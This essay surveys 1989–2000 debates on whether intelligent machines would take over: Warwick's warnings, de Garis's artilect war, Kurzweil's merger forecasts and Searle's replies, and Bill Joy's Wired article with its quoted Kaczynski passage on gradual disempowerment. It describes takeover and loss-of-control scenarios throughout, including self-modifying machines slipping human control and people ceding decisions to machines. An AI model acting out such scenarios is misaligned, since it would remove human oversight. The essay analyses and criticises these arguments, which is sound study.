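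Whitby and Oliver thought that dependence mattered too. When they presented their paper, somebody objected that people already live with technology everywhere, and that most would be surprised by how many motors they have at home. They answered in a note that motors don't run software or communicate with one another. Devices that do both could acquire new functions very quickly, and in Whitby's words a "functional creep" could become a "functional gallop". Whitby and Oliver therefore wanted the public to scrutinise any government order requiring citizens to use a particular technology. They also wanted humans to keep the final say in decisions, and trusted people in power to arrange this. Warwick's military example is a reason to doubt that those in power would do so, because a government that waits for a human decision may lose to one that doesn't.

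### Human farms and a treaty

Warwick predicted human farms and perhaps human pets, an image that recurs throughout the debate. Andrew reports that the book goes much further, with a worst case in which machines exploit people as people have exploited farm and draught animals. In a later chapter, Warwick suggests that machines might hunt humans for sport or stage gladiatorial combats. He had reasoned in 1995 that people can't expect generosity from intelligent robots when people aren't generous to less intelligent animals.

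Warwick's premises lead more naturally to neglect or extermination than to slavery. People farm animals for meat, milk and wool, and they once used horses and oxen because they had no engines. A machine that does everything better than a human would gain nothing from human labour, and would have to feed and house the labourers. Machines might need human workers for a while if they could think well but handled objects poorly, as was roughly true of the robots Warwick knew, but he expected machines to surpass people in practical skills too.

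In 1997 Warwick proposed an urgent "anti-proliferation treaty". A treaty would at least address the off-switch problem, because two countries that can't safely disarm alone might do so together. But governments would have to agree on what to prohibit. The intelligence Warwick feared could be harder for inspectors to find than missiles, because it might be a program running on the same computers as a bank's accounts.

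In August 1998 a surgeon put a glass capsule under the skin of Warwick's arm, and for nine days sensors at Reading opened doors and switched on lights when he approached. By 1999 he was instead recommending that people connect their brains to machine intelligence. He told Salon that this might save them, and called it "a race against time". He also said that humans would be crazy to give machines power over how the world operates, then described his experiments with robots that learn for themselves. Durant had already wondered why Warwick continued to do research in cybernetics if he believed that robots would come to rule.

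### The statement of December 2000

Reviewers found the book more enjoyable than convincing. When the University of Illinois Press reissued *March of the Machines* in 2004, it quoted the *Guardian* calling it "an entertaining read" and the *Daily Telegraph* calling it "grippingly horrible". Andrew also enjoyed it, but thought Warwick underestimated how much less adaptable machines were than living things. He took the general warning seriously and was more worried about what humans might do with machines while still nominally in charge. People might use machines in their own wars, ignore the machines' side effects, or come to depend on systems that seemed reliable but contained an undiscovered fault.

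The implant attracted harsher comment. Journalists nicknamed Warwick "Professor Cyborg" and "Captain Cyborg". Salon quoted the *Guardian* on his "stunt in cybernetics" and the *Glasgow Herald* on a "publicity-hungry scientist" with "party tricks". Sian Griffiths reviewed his next book, *QI*, in Times Higher Education (*Slaves of the machines*, 2000). She wrote that the machine takeover sounded "supremely silly" when put baldly, but she admired his attack on IQ tests and thought universities would be more fun if more professors were like him.

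In December 2000 Warwick gave the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, a famous series for children. Britain's oldest and largest AI body, the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour, objected in public through its committee. Colton (2000), in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, wrote on its behalf that Warwick's opinions were far removed from the majority view in AI and that he was no spokesman for the subject. The committee called him a "computologer", someone who exploits computer science to tell the future as astrologers exploit astronomy. It applied the same word to Penrose, who had said that computers would never be intelligent.

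The committee answered some of Warwick's claims. It made clear to listeners that he did not speak for British AI. It also pointed out that a badge on his shirt would have opened the same doors as the implant, which refutes the idea that the implant had made him a cyborg in any interesting sense.

The statement didn't address the argument about machines. Colton gave no reason to think that machines would stay less intelligent than people, that armies would keep them away from weapons, or that anyone could switch them off. He said that AI researchers, to discourage people like Warwick, "refrain from making predictions about the long-term future of AI" and preferred to work on automating tasks such as proving theorems and beating chess grandmasters. This is a respectable policy for a scientist, but it means the majority view included no prediction that Warwick was wrong. The committee also cited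 no survey of its members' beliefs, so parents could not learn from the statement whether most experts thought a takeover was impossible, centuries away or just embarrassing to discuss.

Chris Malcolm, another critic, addressed the arguments themselves. He set up a web page, *Why robots won't rule the world* (Malcolm, 2000), to collect the case against machine succession, and was surprised that so many well-educated people needed it explained. Colton had asked for a reasoned debate too, and Whitby and Oliver had offered one nine months earlier. They had congratulated Warwick, de Garis and Moravec on starting a public debate, and suggested it was "time now for a little more reason".

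### De Garis and the artilect

Hugo de Garis, an Australian with degrees in mathematics and physics, decided at 40 to take a doctorate in AI. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, an essay written in May 1989 for a philosophy journal, de Garis (1990) compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom had thought hard about what splitting the atom would mean for humanity. He expected engineers to build brain-like computers within one or two generations. He called such a machine an "artilect", short for artificial intellect, and considered it more dangerous than an atomic bomb, because a bomb is "totally stupid" and people control it.

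De Garis accepted that engineers would build intelligent machines that remained obedient, but he didn't count these as artilects. He worried about a machine that could modify its own structure, try out the changes, and keep those that worked. He thought it would have no settled standard for judging changes to its highest-level goals, and might have to fall back on survival, as living things do. Its "moral circuits" might then change until it no longer felt any sympathy for people. Asimov's laws, or any other moral code that engineers gave it at the start, would not protect against random changes to the machine itself.

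De Garis's account of how control might fail is more specific than Warwick's, and it doesn't depend on the machine disliking orders. But de Garis wrote that an artilect is "by definition" beyond human control, so the important question is why anyone would build one if obedient machines could do the work. He also calls the changes random, yet he expects artilects to discover new principles of intelligence and use them to redesign themselves. A designer that understands those principles has less need for random changes.

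De Garis's numbers grew much larger over the next decade. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he imagined a computer the size of an asteroid that stores one bit on each of a trillion trillion trillion (10³⁶) atoms and changes each bit 10¹⁵ times a second. He gave its capacity as 10⁵⁵ bit changes a second, compared with about 10¹⁶ for a human brain. His figures multiply to only 10⁵¹, ten thousand times less than he stated but still far more than his figure for the brain. A more serious problem with the comparison is that changing bits is not the same as thinking. De Garis conceded that speed and size don't guarantee intelligence, but he continued to say that artilects could be trillions of trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than people.

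### Cosmists, Terrans and billions of dead

De Garis expected humanity to split over whether to build artilects. "Cosmists" would favour building them, seeing this as the next stage of evolution and almost as a religion. "Terrans" ("Terras" in 1989) would oppose it, because nobody could ever be certain that artilects would treat people well. In the 1989 essay, he hoped that the Cosmists might move to a distant planet and take the risk there, but admitted that the artilects could come back.

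By the time *Wired* interviewed de Garis in 1997, he expected a fight between the Terrans and the Cosmists. Hal Finney described the interview to the Extropians list in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997) and compared de Garis's forecast with Moravec's. Moravec thought that machines in space would leave Earth alone for a time, whereas de Garis thought that the Terrans would pursue the Cosmists into space to destroy them and that the Cosmists would arm themselves as quickly as they could. Finney remarked that de Garis, who was then trying to build an artificial brain of a million neurons, seemed to have some way to go.

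De Garis (2001) set out the reasoning at length in *The Artilect War*. In his forecast, people buy household robots and replace them every few years with better ones, until they notice that the robots are catching up with them in intelligence. Commercial and military competition, especially between the United States and China, keeps the research going. The Terrans conclude that the only way to reduce the risk to zero is never to build an artilect, and that killing a few million Cosmists is justifiable if it saves billions of people. The Cosmists anticipate this and prepare to defend themselves. The two sides go to war in the second half of the twenty-first century, and most of the human race may die in a conflict meant to prevent its extinction. Whitby and Oliver's question about what would motivate the machines doesn't apply to this forecast, because people do the killing and no artilect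 needs to harm anyone.

De Garis arrived at "gigadeath", his word for billions of deaths, by extending a graph. He estimated that about 200 million people had died for political reasons in the twentieth century, and assumed that the toll would keep rising as weapons became more powerful. At best this shows how many people a great war might kill, not whether there will be one. Nuclear weapons, the most powerful of the century, arrived in 1945, and the countries that had them avoided war with one another for more than fifty years.

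De Garis had somewhat better evidence that people would disagree. He often asked lecture audiences to vote, expecting about one in ten to side with the Cosmists, but they split roughly evenly. However, people who attend a lecture on artificial brains are not typical, and raising a hand commits them to nothing. He also predicted that billions of people would feel as torn as he did. That fits poorly with a war of extermination, since people who are torn usually look for a compromise. He considered the choice binary, although in the same chapter he imagined robot owners asking whether the law could cap a machine's intelligence at a useful level.

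Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew de Garis slightly, wrote in *Hugo de Garis* that he found the politics much less convincing than the science. He doubted that there would be another world war, and expected any such war to be about religion, money and national pride. But he thought the dispute between those who welcomed AI and those who feared it would be important for the next hundred years.

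### Why he went on building

All this time de Garis was trying to build artificial brains. In Japan he designed the CAM-Brain Machine, which evolved small neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the connections between brain cells. The machine generated many networks, compared each one's output with the output its user wanted, kept the best, and produced variations on them for the next round. Goertzel reports that it did this as fast as 10,000 ordinary personal computers could. But users had to specify the exact output they wanted for each input, which is impossible for a skill like dealing with other people, so the machine was nothing like an artilect that sets its own standards. De Garis told Goertzel that real AI was many decades away and that nobody had any idea how the brain works.

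De Garis defended his work mainly by arguing that it would be premature to stop, because for the next thirty or forty years artificial brains would clean houses, teach children and take over boring and dangerous jobs. He thought people should hold the debate early and decide once the machines threatened to become much more intelligent. He said he was raising the alarm so that humanity could stop the Cosmists if it chose.

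His own forecast undermines this plan, because he expected the industry to become so large, and so important to armies, that it would be almost impossible to stop. If so, stopping gets harder with each year of useful products, and is easiest before anyone depends on the machines. He could have answered that one researcher's resignation would change very little. He might also have promised to build only obedient machines, which would be good enough for cleaning houses, but he wanted to make his brains as intelligent as they could be.

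The idea of building something godlike filled de Garis with religious awe, and he wrote that he was publicly a Terran and privately a Cosmist. He judged one artilect to be worth a trillion trillion human beings, and thought that never building one would be a greater tragedy than losing the human species. Yet his second wife's mother had died at Auschwitz, and he was horrified that history might call him "the father of gigadeath".

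To justify his preference, de Garis asked readers to imagine that a visitor came to Earth three billion years ago and altered all the bacteria so that they could never evolve into larger creatures, which would have meant no Einstein and no Beethoven. He asked whether that would have been a tragedy, even though larger creatures later ate enormous numbers of bacteria. Most readers will probably agree that something would have been lost, but they are larger creatures themselves and know what it was. De Garis said that people are too stupid to recognise what artilects might achieve, which makes it hard to see how he could know that it would be worth the loss. The story is also a poor precedent for extinction, because bacteria had no plans or children to grieve for and still exist in vast numbers.

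Some people hoped to avoid the conflict by adding machine parts to human brains, as Warwick recommended. De Garis thought this naive because it would work only if everybody changed at the same rate. He also thought Terrans would hate an "artilect in human disguise" as much as any other, or more, because they couldn't easily recognise one. He imagined a mother who adds a computer the size of a grain of sugar to her newborn baby's brain. By his estimate, the child would spend about a trillionth of its mental capacity on human thoughts, and he concluded that the mother had in effect killed her baby. That doesn't follow from the fraction alone, since a child who gained new abilities might keep every human thought and feeling it would have had without them. His point about unequal rates is harder to answer, because even people who wanted to merge with machines would have to live alongside neighbours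 who refused or couldn't afford it.

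## Ray Kurzweil's promise of a merger and John Searle's reply

De Garis thought it naive to hope that people could keep up with machines by adding machine parts to their brains. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had produced a reading machine for the blind, a music synthesizer and speech-recognition systems, based his forecast on that hope. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) opens by predicting that human beings will no longer be the most intelligent entities on the planet before the twenty-first century is over. He takes this back in the next sentence, saying that its truth "depends on how we define human".

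If people can gradually become machines, most of them may be among the machines that surpass humanity. There would then be no separate human race to enslave, exterminate or support in retirement. Kurzweil still worried. He noted that several kinds of early human made tools but only the cleverest and most aggressive survived, and that this "may not bode well" once machines are ahead in technology. He also expected machines to have their own values, which might differ from ours. His answer therefore works only if people merge with machines in time and survive the merger.

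### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by about 2020, when the parts of a transistor would be a few atoms thick, so he could not rely on it alone. He plotted 49 machines dated between 1900 and 1998 by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. The machines used five technologies in turn: mechanical parts, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. The number kept growing through every change of technology, and its growth sped up. It doubled every three years at the start of the century, every two years in the 1950s and 1960s, and every year by the late 1990s. Kurzweil concluded that a sixth technology would take over from the flat silicon chip "without missing a beat", and suggested chips with circuits stacked in three dimensions.

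He explained the pattern by a general law. Kurzweil (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, later put it briefly: each stage of evolution uses the more capable methods from the last stage to create the next, so progress speeds up. The argument in the book has more steps:

1. An evolutionary process keeps a record of what has worked. Living things have DNA, and engineers have drawings and databases.
2. The process builds on this record, so its "order" increases exponentially. By order Kurzweil means information that fits a purpose, such as survival.
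3. As order increases, the time between important events gets shorter.
4. The valuable products of the process, including computing power, therefore arrive faster and faster.

On this view, technology continues biological evolution. The first cells took billions of years to appear, and the basic body plans of animals took hundreds of millions. People took tens of thousands of years to discover that a stone sharpened on both sides makes a better tool, but in the 1990s the World Wide Web took only a few years to develop.

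Kurzweil knew that exponential growth usually stops, as when rabbits in a new country multiply until they meet a predator or run out of room. But he argued that an evolving technology needs only its own accumulated order and the disorder around it, which supplies new options, and that both are unlimited. His argument leaves out the money, energy and factories that engineers also need.

The second step of the argument is the weakest. Nobody has a unit for order, so nobody can check that it grows exponentially. Even if each improvement builds on earlier results, growth could be slower if each one is harder to find than the last. The list of important events also depends on who makes it, and recent events tend to look important to people who lived through them. The chart of computers is much better evidence because it has a unit, but it contains only four changes of technology. Kurzweil mentions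 a rival explanation from Randy Isaac of IBM, who thought Moore's law might be just a set of expectations and goals within the industry. If Isaac was right, the growth lasts as long as companies find it worth paying for.

### Counting the brain's connections

Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. Kurzweil counted connections between neurons instead, as he explains in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*:

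100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 2,000 times Moravec's 1988 estimate and 200 times his 1999 estimate. A factor of 2,000 is about eleven doublings, and a factor of 200 is a little under eight. If computing power doubles every year, Kurzweil's higher estimate delays the date by eleven years at most. If it doubles every two years, the delay is fifteen to twenty-two years. Proving that he miscounted the brain's connections would therefore weaken his forecast much less than showing that the doubling will stop, which is why Kurzweil needed his law of accelerating returns.

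Kurzweil's dates were more precise than his figures justified. He estimated that the most advanced computers of 1999 were about a million times simpler than the brain, give or take a factor of ten or a hundred. If computing power doubled every year, it would close a millionfold gap in twenty years, which gives his date of 2019 or 2020. Moravec also saw a millionfold gap between a personal computer and the brain, although his estimate of the brain's power was 200 times lower. The two men were probably counting different things, since the work done at one connection in the brain is not the same as one instruction in a computer program. Kurzweil also expected a $1,000 computer to perform a trillion calculations per second in 2009. To reach his estimate for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶, by 2019, its speed would have to double every eight or nine months, faster than the yearly doubling he gave.

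Kurzweil accepted that a powerful computer would not be intelligent without the right software, which he hoped to obtain by copying the brain. Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) describes two ways to do this. Technicians could freeze the brain of someone about to die and examine it one very thin slice at a time, recording every connection. Later, microscopic robots could scan a living brain from inside its capillaries. Kurzweil expected people to have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029. He cited the Human Genome Project as a precedent. It had looked as if it would take thousands of years, but it finished on time because sequencing speed doubled every year. The project shows how quickly people can collect such data, but biologists who had the whole genome still had to find out what most of it did.

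### 2019, 2029 and 2099

Kurzweil describes the future in the present tense and ends his chapters with conversations with Molly, an imaginary reader who grows older as the book goes on.

Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 a $1,000 device would roughly equal a human brain. Computers would be in walls, clothes and bodies, and glasses or contact lenses would project images straight onto the retina. People would be beginning to take automated personalities as teachers, companions and lovers.

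By 2029, after ten more doublings in ten years, the same money buys the power of a thousand brains. Implants that improve perception, memory and reasoning are coming onto the market. Machines have read everything people have written. They claim to be conscious, and most people believe them. Molly sits in on meetings of a census commission that cannot decide who counts as a person, since machine minds can merge or divide. She holds the patent on an invention by her companion George, a virtual intelligence, because he has no legal standing.

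Kurzweil predicts that by 2099 there will no longer be a clear distinction between humans and computers. People who exist as software will vastly outnumber those who still think with neurons, and life expectancy will no longer be a useful term. In his depiction of that year, a character named Molly has merged her mind with George's and is composing a symphony that an unenhanced person could not hear or follow.

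The details fit the promise of a merger rather badly, because anyone who merges after 2029 is joining a society that machines already run. In 2029 the implants are only just becoming available, but machines already decide most court cases, officially as agents of human judges. Molly says there is "really no choice", because the issues are too complicated and human judges would take too long. Machines also review any significant human decision before carrying it out. Kurzweil presents this as a joke about bureaucracy, but the humans have lost control by delegating, without any rebellion, and nobody is left who could do the work instead.

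It is also unclear how much of Molly is left by 2099. Kurzweil asks her whether the merger is like a female spider devouring a little male. She replies that George is the big spider, and that she keeps her old personality because it has "sentimental value". De Garis had raised a similar worry when he imagined a child whose human thoughts took up a trillionth of its mind. In a review of the book, Fourmilab (2011) doubted that such beings would have identities and goals that present-day humans could understand. If they do not, it makes little practical difference to an outsider whether their ancestors were people or programs.

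Humans without implants will be outsiders, unable to take any meaningful part in conversations with those who have them. After the merger, enhanced humans, rather than machines alone, will surpass those who refuse implants or cannot pay for them.

### Symbols and stomachs

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Kurzweil's book in The New York Review of Books in April 1999, under the title "I Married a Computer". He assumed, for the sake of argument, that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, but claimed that this was irrelevant to whether they would understand or experience anything.

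Kurzweil had suggested that Deep Blue was really thinking through the consequences of each move, while Kasparov had little time to think. Searle replied that Kasparov was looking at a chessboard, planning, and no doubt remembering earlier matches, and that Deep Blue did none of this. It manipulated symbols that its programmers used to represent pieces and moves, and the same symbols could have represented baseball plays or dance steps.

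Searle adapted his Chinese Room argument to chess. A man who does not know the game sits in a locked room. People outside pass him symbols, and he looks them up in a rule book and passes other symbols back. The symbols stand for positions and moves, and if the rules are good enough, he wins. The people outside think he is a fine player, but he does not know that he is playing. Searle concluded that if following the rules does not make the man understand chess, running them as a program does not make a computer understand it either.

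Searle then accused Kurzweil of confusing a simulation with the real thing. He thought expecting a computer simulation of the brain to be conscious was as mistaken as expecting a simulation of the stomach to digest a pizza. A printed claim of consciousness would not change this, because he could already make his own computer print "I am conscious". The same objection applied to programs modelled on networks of neurons, because an ordinary computer can carry out any computation that they can.

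Searle also argued that a circuit adds two and two only because people interpret its voltages as numbers, just as a piece of paper is a dollar bill only because people treat it as one. The paper's chemical properties, by contrast, don't depend on what anyone thinks. When we call a machine more intelligent than a person, we may mean that it has a richer mental life, or only that it gives us better results. Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power support only the claim about better results.

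Searle was less hostile to machines than many of his opponents assumed. He considered the brain a machine, and in a letter to The New York Review of Books after its March 1990 review of a book by Penrose, he denied believing that being made of transistors would prevent a computer from being conscious. He had no objection in principle to an artificial brain made of some other material, provided it had the brain's power to cause consciousness. But he argued that nobody knew how the brain does this, and that running a program does not guarantee consciousness.

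### Kurzweil's letter and Searle's answer

Kurzweil's reply appeared in The New York Review of Books in May, with an answer from Searle. Kurzweil complained that Searle had caricatured his argument. He had written that computing power was necessary but not sufficient, and his main thesis was that engineers would learn how to organise it by studying the brain.

Kurzweil answered Searle's Chinese Room argument much as Moravec had answered McGinn, saying that any understanding belongs to the whole system and not to the man in the room. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," Kurzweil wrote. He added that a competent questioner would soon expose anyone who did not understand a language.

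Searle answered that the man fails to understand because neither he nor the whole computer has any way to get from the symbols to what they mean. Neither Searle nor Kurzweil proved his case here. Searle's claim about the whole computer was the point in dispute, and it doesn't follow from a fact about one of its parts. Kurzweil's competent questioner can expose a lack of understanding only if understanding always shows in behaviour, which Searle denied. In a longer reply, quoted by Angelica (2001) in the mailing-list message *RE*, Kurzweil argued that Searle's reasoning would also deny understanding to the human brain. Searle could accept that brain signals mean nothing on their own, because he thought we know from our own case that brains somehow produce understanding, and we have no such knowledge about computers. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April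 8, 1999*, saw the dispute as a clash between the intuitions of traditional philosophers and a new science of mind.

Kurzweil and Searle made more progress when they argued about the stomach. Kurzweil said he was proposing a "functionally equivalent re-creation", not a simulation or an exact copy, and that a well-designed artificial stomach could digest a pizza. Implants for deafness and Parkinson's disease already did the work of parts of the brain. But an artificial stomach digests food by acting on it chemically, which a program running on a computer does not do, so the example supports Searle's view that the physical device matters. Searle had already pointed out in his review that appealing to implants abandons Kurzweil's claim that "we will be software, not hardware".

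Searle replied that "functionally equivalent" has two meanings. His pocket calculator is as good as he is, or better, at producing answers to sums, but it does not produce the conscious thoughts he has while doing them. This concedes to Kurzweil that a computer can produce the same results as a person, even if it may not have the same experience, and that concession matters for the wider debate. A simulated stomach digests no food, but a simulated calculation gives a good answer. The same is true of a chess move, a business plan or an order to fire a missile.

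### Penrose's objection

Penrose disagreed with Searle on this point, because he thought there were results that no computer could produce. He relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, a statement about numbers that is true but that the rules can't prove. A mathematician who knows that the rules are consistent can see that the statement is true. Penrose inferred that mathematicians are not following any such set of rules, and therefore that human understanding is not a computation. He looked for its source in undiscovered physics, at the boundary between quantum theory and gravity.

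Minsky answered that people often believe things that are false. There is no reason to suppose that a mathematician's reasoning is consistent, and Gödel's theorem does not limit what an inconsistent reasoner can prove. Penrose's argument also fails if the reasoning is consistent. A mathematician's brain might follow a consistent program that is too long for anyone to check. The mathematician could not then know that the program was consistent, and so could not be sure that its Gödel statement was true. A computer could be in the same position. Penrose needed mathematicians who are reliable and who also know their own rules well enough to be certain that they are, and he had not shown that any exist.

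### If the objections are correct

Searle's objection is most damaging to Kurzweil's offer of immortality. Someone who moves into a computer, and keeps backup copies in case of accidents, may die and leave behind a program that talks as he did, without anyone noticing. Kurzweil predicted that people would believe machines that claim to be conscious, and in Scientific American he agreed that no objective test can settle whether they are. Gradual replacement, one small implant at a time, does not provide a test either. If each implant does the job of the neurons it replaces, the patient will keep saying he feels fine whether or not he still feels anything, and a whole population could make the change relying on such reports.

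If Searle was right, the future that Moravec and Minsky welcomed would leave the planet to machines that feel nothing, as Penrose had warned. People who regard the machines as heirs therefore have more at stake in this argument than people who fear them, and building more capable machines could not settle it.

Kurzweil's promise has a problem even if Searle is wrong and a machine copy can be conscious. Kurzweil admitted that a person who walks into a scanner may walk out and meet a machine that remembers his childhood and claims to be him. The original will call it an impostor. Searle asked in The New York Review of Books which of a million copies would vote, own the house and be married to the wife. A conscious copy may be a good thing to leave behind, but it does not obviously save the life of the person in the scanner. At most, the promise of survival holds for people who change gradually.

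Searle's argument does little to counter the fear of machines, since he had granted them every ability in Kurzweil's book. He compared Deep Blue to a steel robot that carries a football and that no human can tackle, and called both irrelevant to human concerns. That is true of a game, because people can refuse to let the robot play, but not of a machine that competes for somebody's job or of an enemy's weapons. Warwick's case for a takeover did not depend on machines being conscious.

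Penrose's objection would be much more reassuring if it were sound, since computers might then never match human understanding and the runaway Good described might never start. But his conclusion covers only computers, and engineers who discovered the missing physics might build it into another kind of device. Even if machines never gained human mathematical insight, they could still do most paid work or fire weapons before a human can decide, since neither requires insight into Gödel's theorem.

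## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research

Unlike most of Kurzweil's critics, Bill Joy thought the forecasts were probably right, and they frightened him. Joy had led the design of Berkeley Unix, an operating system that became standard in universities, and later cofounded the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) asked his fellow technologists to give up some of their research. Given Joy's career and *Wired*'s enthusiasm for new technology over most of a decade, readers could not easily dismiss either as hostile to computers.

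Joy dated his worry to the autumn of 1998. He was sitting in a hotel bar with John Searle after a conference when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument he and Searle had begun on a panel. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle said this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always regarded such talk as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. He left with part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and reading it made him sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

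### The passage by Kaczynski

Joy was most troubled by a passage that Kurzweil had quoted from another writer, who supposes that machines can do everything better than people. The writer considers two cases, one in which people let the machines make all their own decisions and one in which people keep control of them.

In the first case, people lose power to machines without meaning to, and without the machines seizing it. As society becomes more complicated and machines become more intelligent, people let machines make more of the decisions because the machines decide better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep everything running are too complex for any human to make, and people depend on the machines so much that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

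In the second case, ordinary people control their own cars and computers, but a tiny elite controls the large systems. Since the elite no longer needs anyone's work, the majority becomes "a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite might exterminate the majority, and a more humane one might lower the birth rate until most of humanity died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would look after everyone's physical needs, give everyone a wholesome hobby and treat anyone who was dissatisfied. People might be happy, but they would have the status of domestic animals.

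Readers of Kurzweil's book learn only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski wrote this passage. Kaczynski, a mathematician whom the press called the Unabomber, killed three people and wounded many others with bombs over seventeen years. The passage comes from his manifesto, which two American newspapers published under duress in 1995 to try to end the bombings. One of his bombs gravely injured David Gelernter, a computer scientist and friend of Joy's, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target.

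Joy wrote that he was no apologist for Kaczynski, whose actions he called murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. But he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage", and said that calling its author a Luddite did not answer the argument. He began handing friends Kurzweil's book, which quoted the passage, and watching their reactions when they discovered who had written it.

In his rebuttal, *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, the engineer and nanotechnology enthusiast Toth-Fejel (2000) found this alarming. He thought that Kaczynski had become the Unabomber by following his premises to their logical conclusion, and that Joy had accepted the same premises. But the passage contains no premise about violence. Someone can believe that people will drift into dependence on machines without believing that killing the researchers is permissible, or even useful.

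Butler and Warwick had already warned of dependence, but Kaczynski explained more clearly how people would become dependent on machines, and his explanation did not require the machines to have a motive for taking over. Kurzweil had himself described courts in 2029 that work this way. Later researchers have developed the idea under the name "gradual disempowerment".

Letting machines make many decisions would not necessarily force people to accept all of them. Airline passengers can't fly the aircraft, but they choose where to go and can switch airlines. People who couldn't follow a machine's reasoning might likewise judge the machine by its results and replace it if they disliked them. But they would need a real alternative and a way to tell good results from bad. An alternative would be harder to find if every supplier used similar machines, and results would be harder to judge if they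 took years to appear.

Toth-Fejel asked why people must become dependent on machines at all, and pointed to the Amish, a community that refuses much of the modern technology its neighbours use. But the Amish live in a country that others defend with modern technology, so their example is weak evidence that a whole country could refuse such machines while its rivals adopted them.

In the second case, the elite can rule only if the machines do what their owners want, so the forecast is about how people would behave. Kaczynski assumed that the powerful tolerate everyone else largely because they need their labour. Toth-Fejel protested that people's worth doesn't depend on the work they can do. Most people would agree, but that wouldn't restrain an elite that ignored it. Democratic institutions might, if they survived the loss of the majority's economic importance. Moravec had relied on their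 survival when he expected retired humans to vote themselves an income.

Joy was surprised by how much Moravec's *Robot* supported Kaczynski. He quoted a passage about South America, where marsupials flourished until a land bridge joined the continent to North America. Within a few thousand years, slightly more efficient northern mammals had eliminated almost all of them. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, superior robots would do the same to humans. Robot companies would compete for matter, energy and space, and drive up their prices until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec thought taxes could prevent this, perhaps for a long time. Joy called the scenario "a textbook dystopia".

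Joy then flew to Los Angeles to consult Danny Hillis, a cofounder of Thinking Machines Corporation, whose judgement he trusted more than anyone's. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Moravec had given Platt the same answer in 1995. It is a poor reply to Kaczynski, who argued that people would lose control by getting used to each change in turn.

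### Replication, knowledge and commerce

Joy's own case covers genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he abbreviated to GNR. He thought they differed from earlier dangerous technologies in three ways.

Joy warned that robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, "but one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". In 25 years of work on computer networks, he had seen messages multiply out of control, but the worst result was a disabled machine or network. An organism or a tiny machine that multiplied in the physical world could do far more harm.

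The technologies that worried Joy depend mainly on knowledge. A country that wanted nuclear weapons needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. Joy expected individuals and small groups to be able to misuse the new technologies without large facilities, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". In genetics, he feared a designed plague like the one in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, which a molecular biologist releases to avenge his family's murder. In nanotechnology, he feared "gray goo", masses of self-copying machines that consume the living world. Drexler had warned that tough artificial bacteria could reduce the biosphere to dust in days.

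Finally, companies were developing GNR technologies for profit and under competitive pressure, whereas governments had built the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories. Joy remarked that nobody makes a profit by publicising the dangers.

Joy gave 2030 as the date for intelligent robots. Until 1999 he had believed that Moore's law might end in about 2010, but recent work on circuits made from individual molecules persuaded him that it could continue for another thirty years. Doubling in power about every eighteen months, computers would by then be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and he thought this was enough for Kurzweil's and Moravec's plans. Once an intelligent robot existed, Joy thought, it was "only a small step" to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself.

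Joy's general argument fits robots less well than germs. A lone terrorist might release a plague, but the computers in Joy's forecast would come from expensive factories, and companies or governments would probably build the first superintelligent machine openly. Joy feared that such a machine would replace humanity, which is a different danger from a terrorist using a weapon. The machine might also be easier to control than germs, at least at first, because inspectors can find a chip factory more easily than a test tube. Joy never examined this possibility because he grouped the three technologies together by their ability to replicate.

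Joy also drew on his twenty years as a programmer trying to make computers reliable. He thought that people overestimate their ability to design things, and that a world of intelligent robots was unlikely to work out as its designers hoped. The same experience could equally have made him doubt the predicted date for such robots, since the software might take much longer than the hardware. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, objected that faster chips would not necessarily get smarter. Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, defended Joy on this point and called the scepticism shortsighted, arguing that machines were already "getting smarter".

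To show how serious the risk was, Joy cited two estimates. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil thought humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through". Neither man had calculated his figure from past cases, because there are none. Joy added in his notes that Leslie's figure would rise for anyone who accepts Brandon Carter's doomsday argument. Carter reasoned that if humanity lasted for many more centuries and colonised the galaxy, people alive today would be among the very earliest humans, an unlikely position. This gives some reason to expect a shorter future, but it can only adjust an existing estimate. The two estimates show little more than that informed people took extinction seriously.

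### The atomic scientists

Joy thought that the physicists who built the atomic bomb had shown how hard it is to stop dangerous research once it has begun. J. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues started because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Before the first test, they worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and went ahead after a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. Joy quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said the Americans dropped the bomb on Japan because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no".

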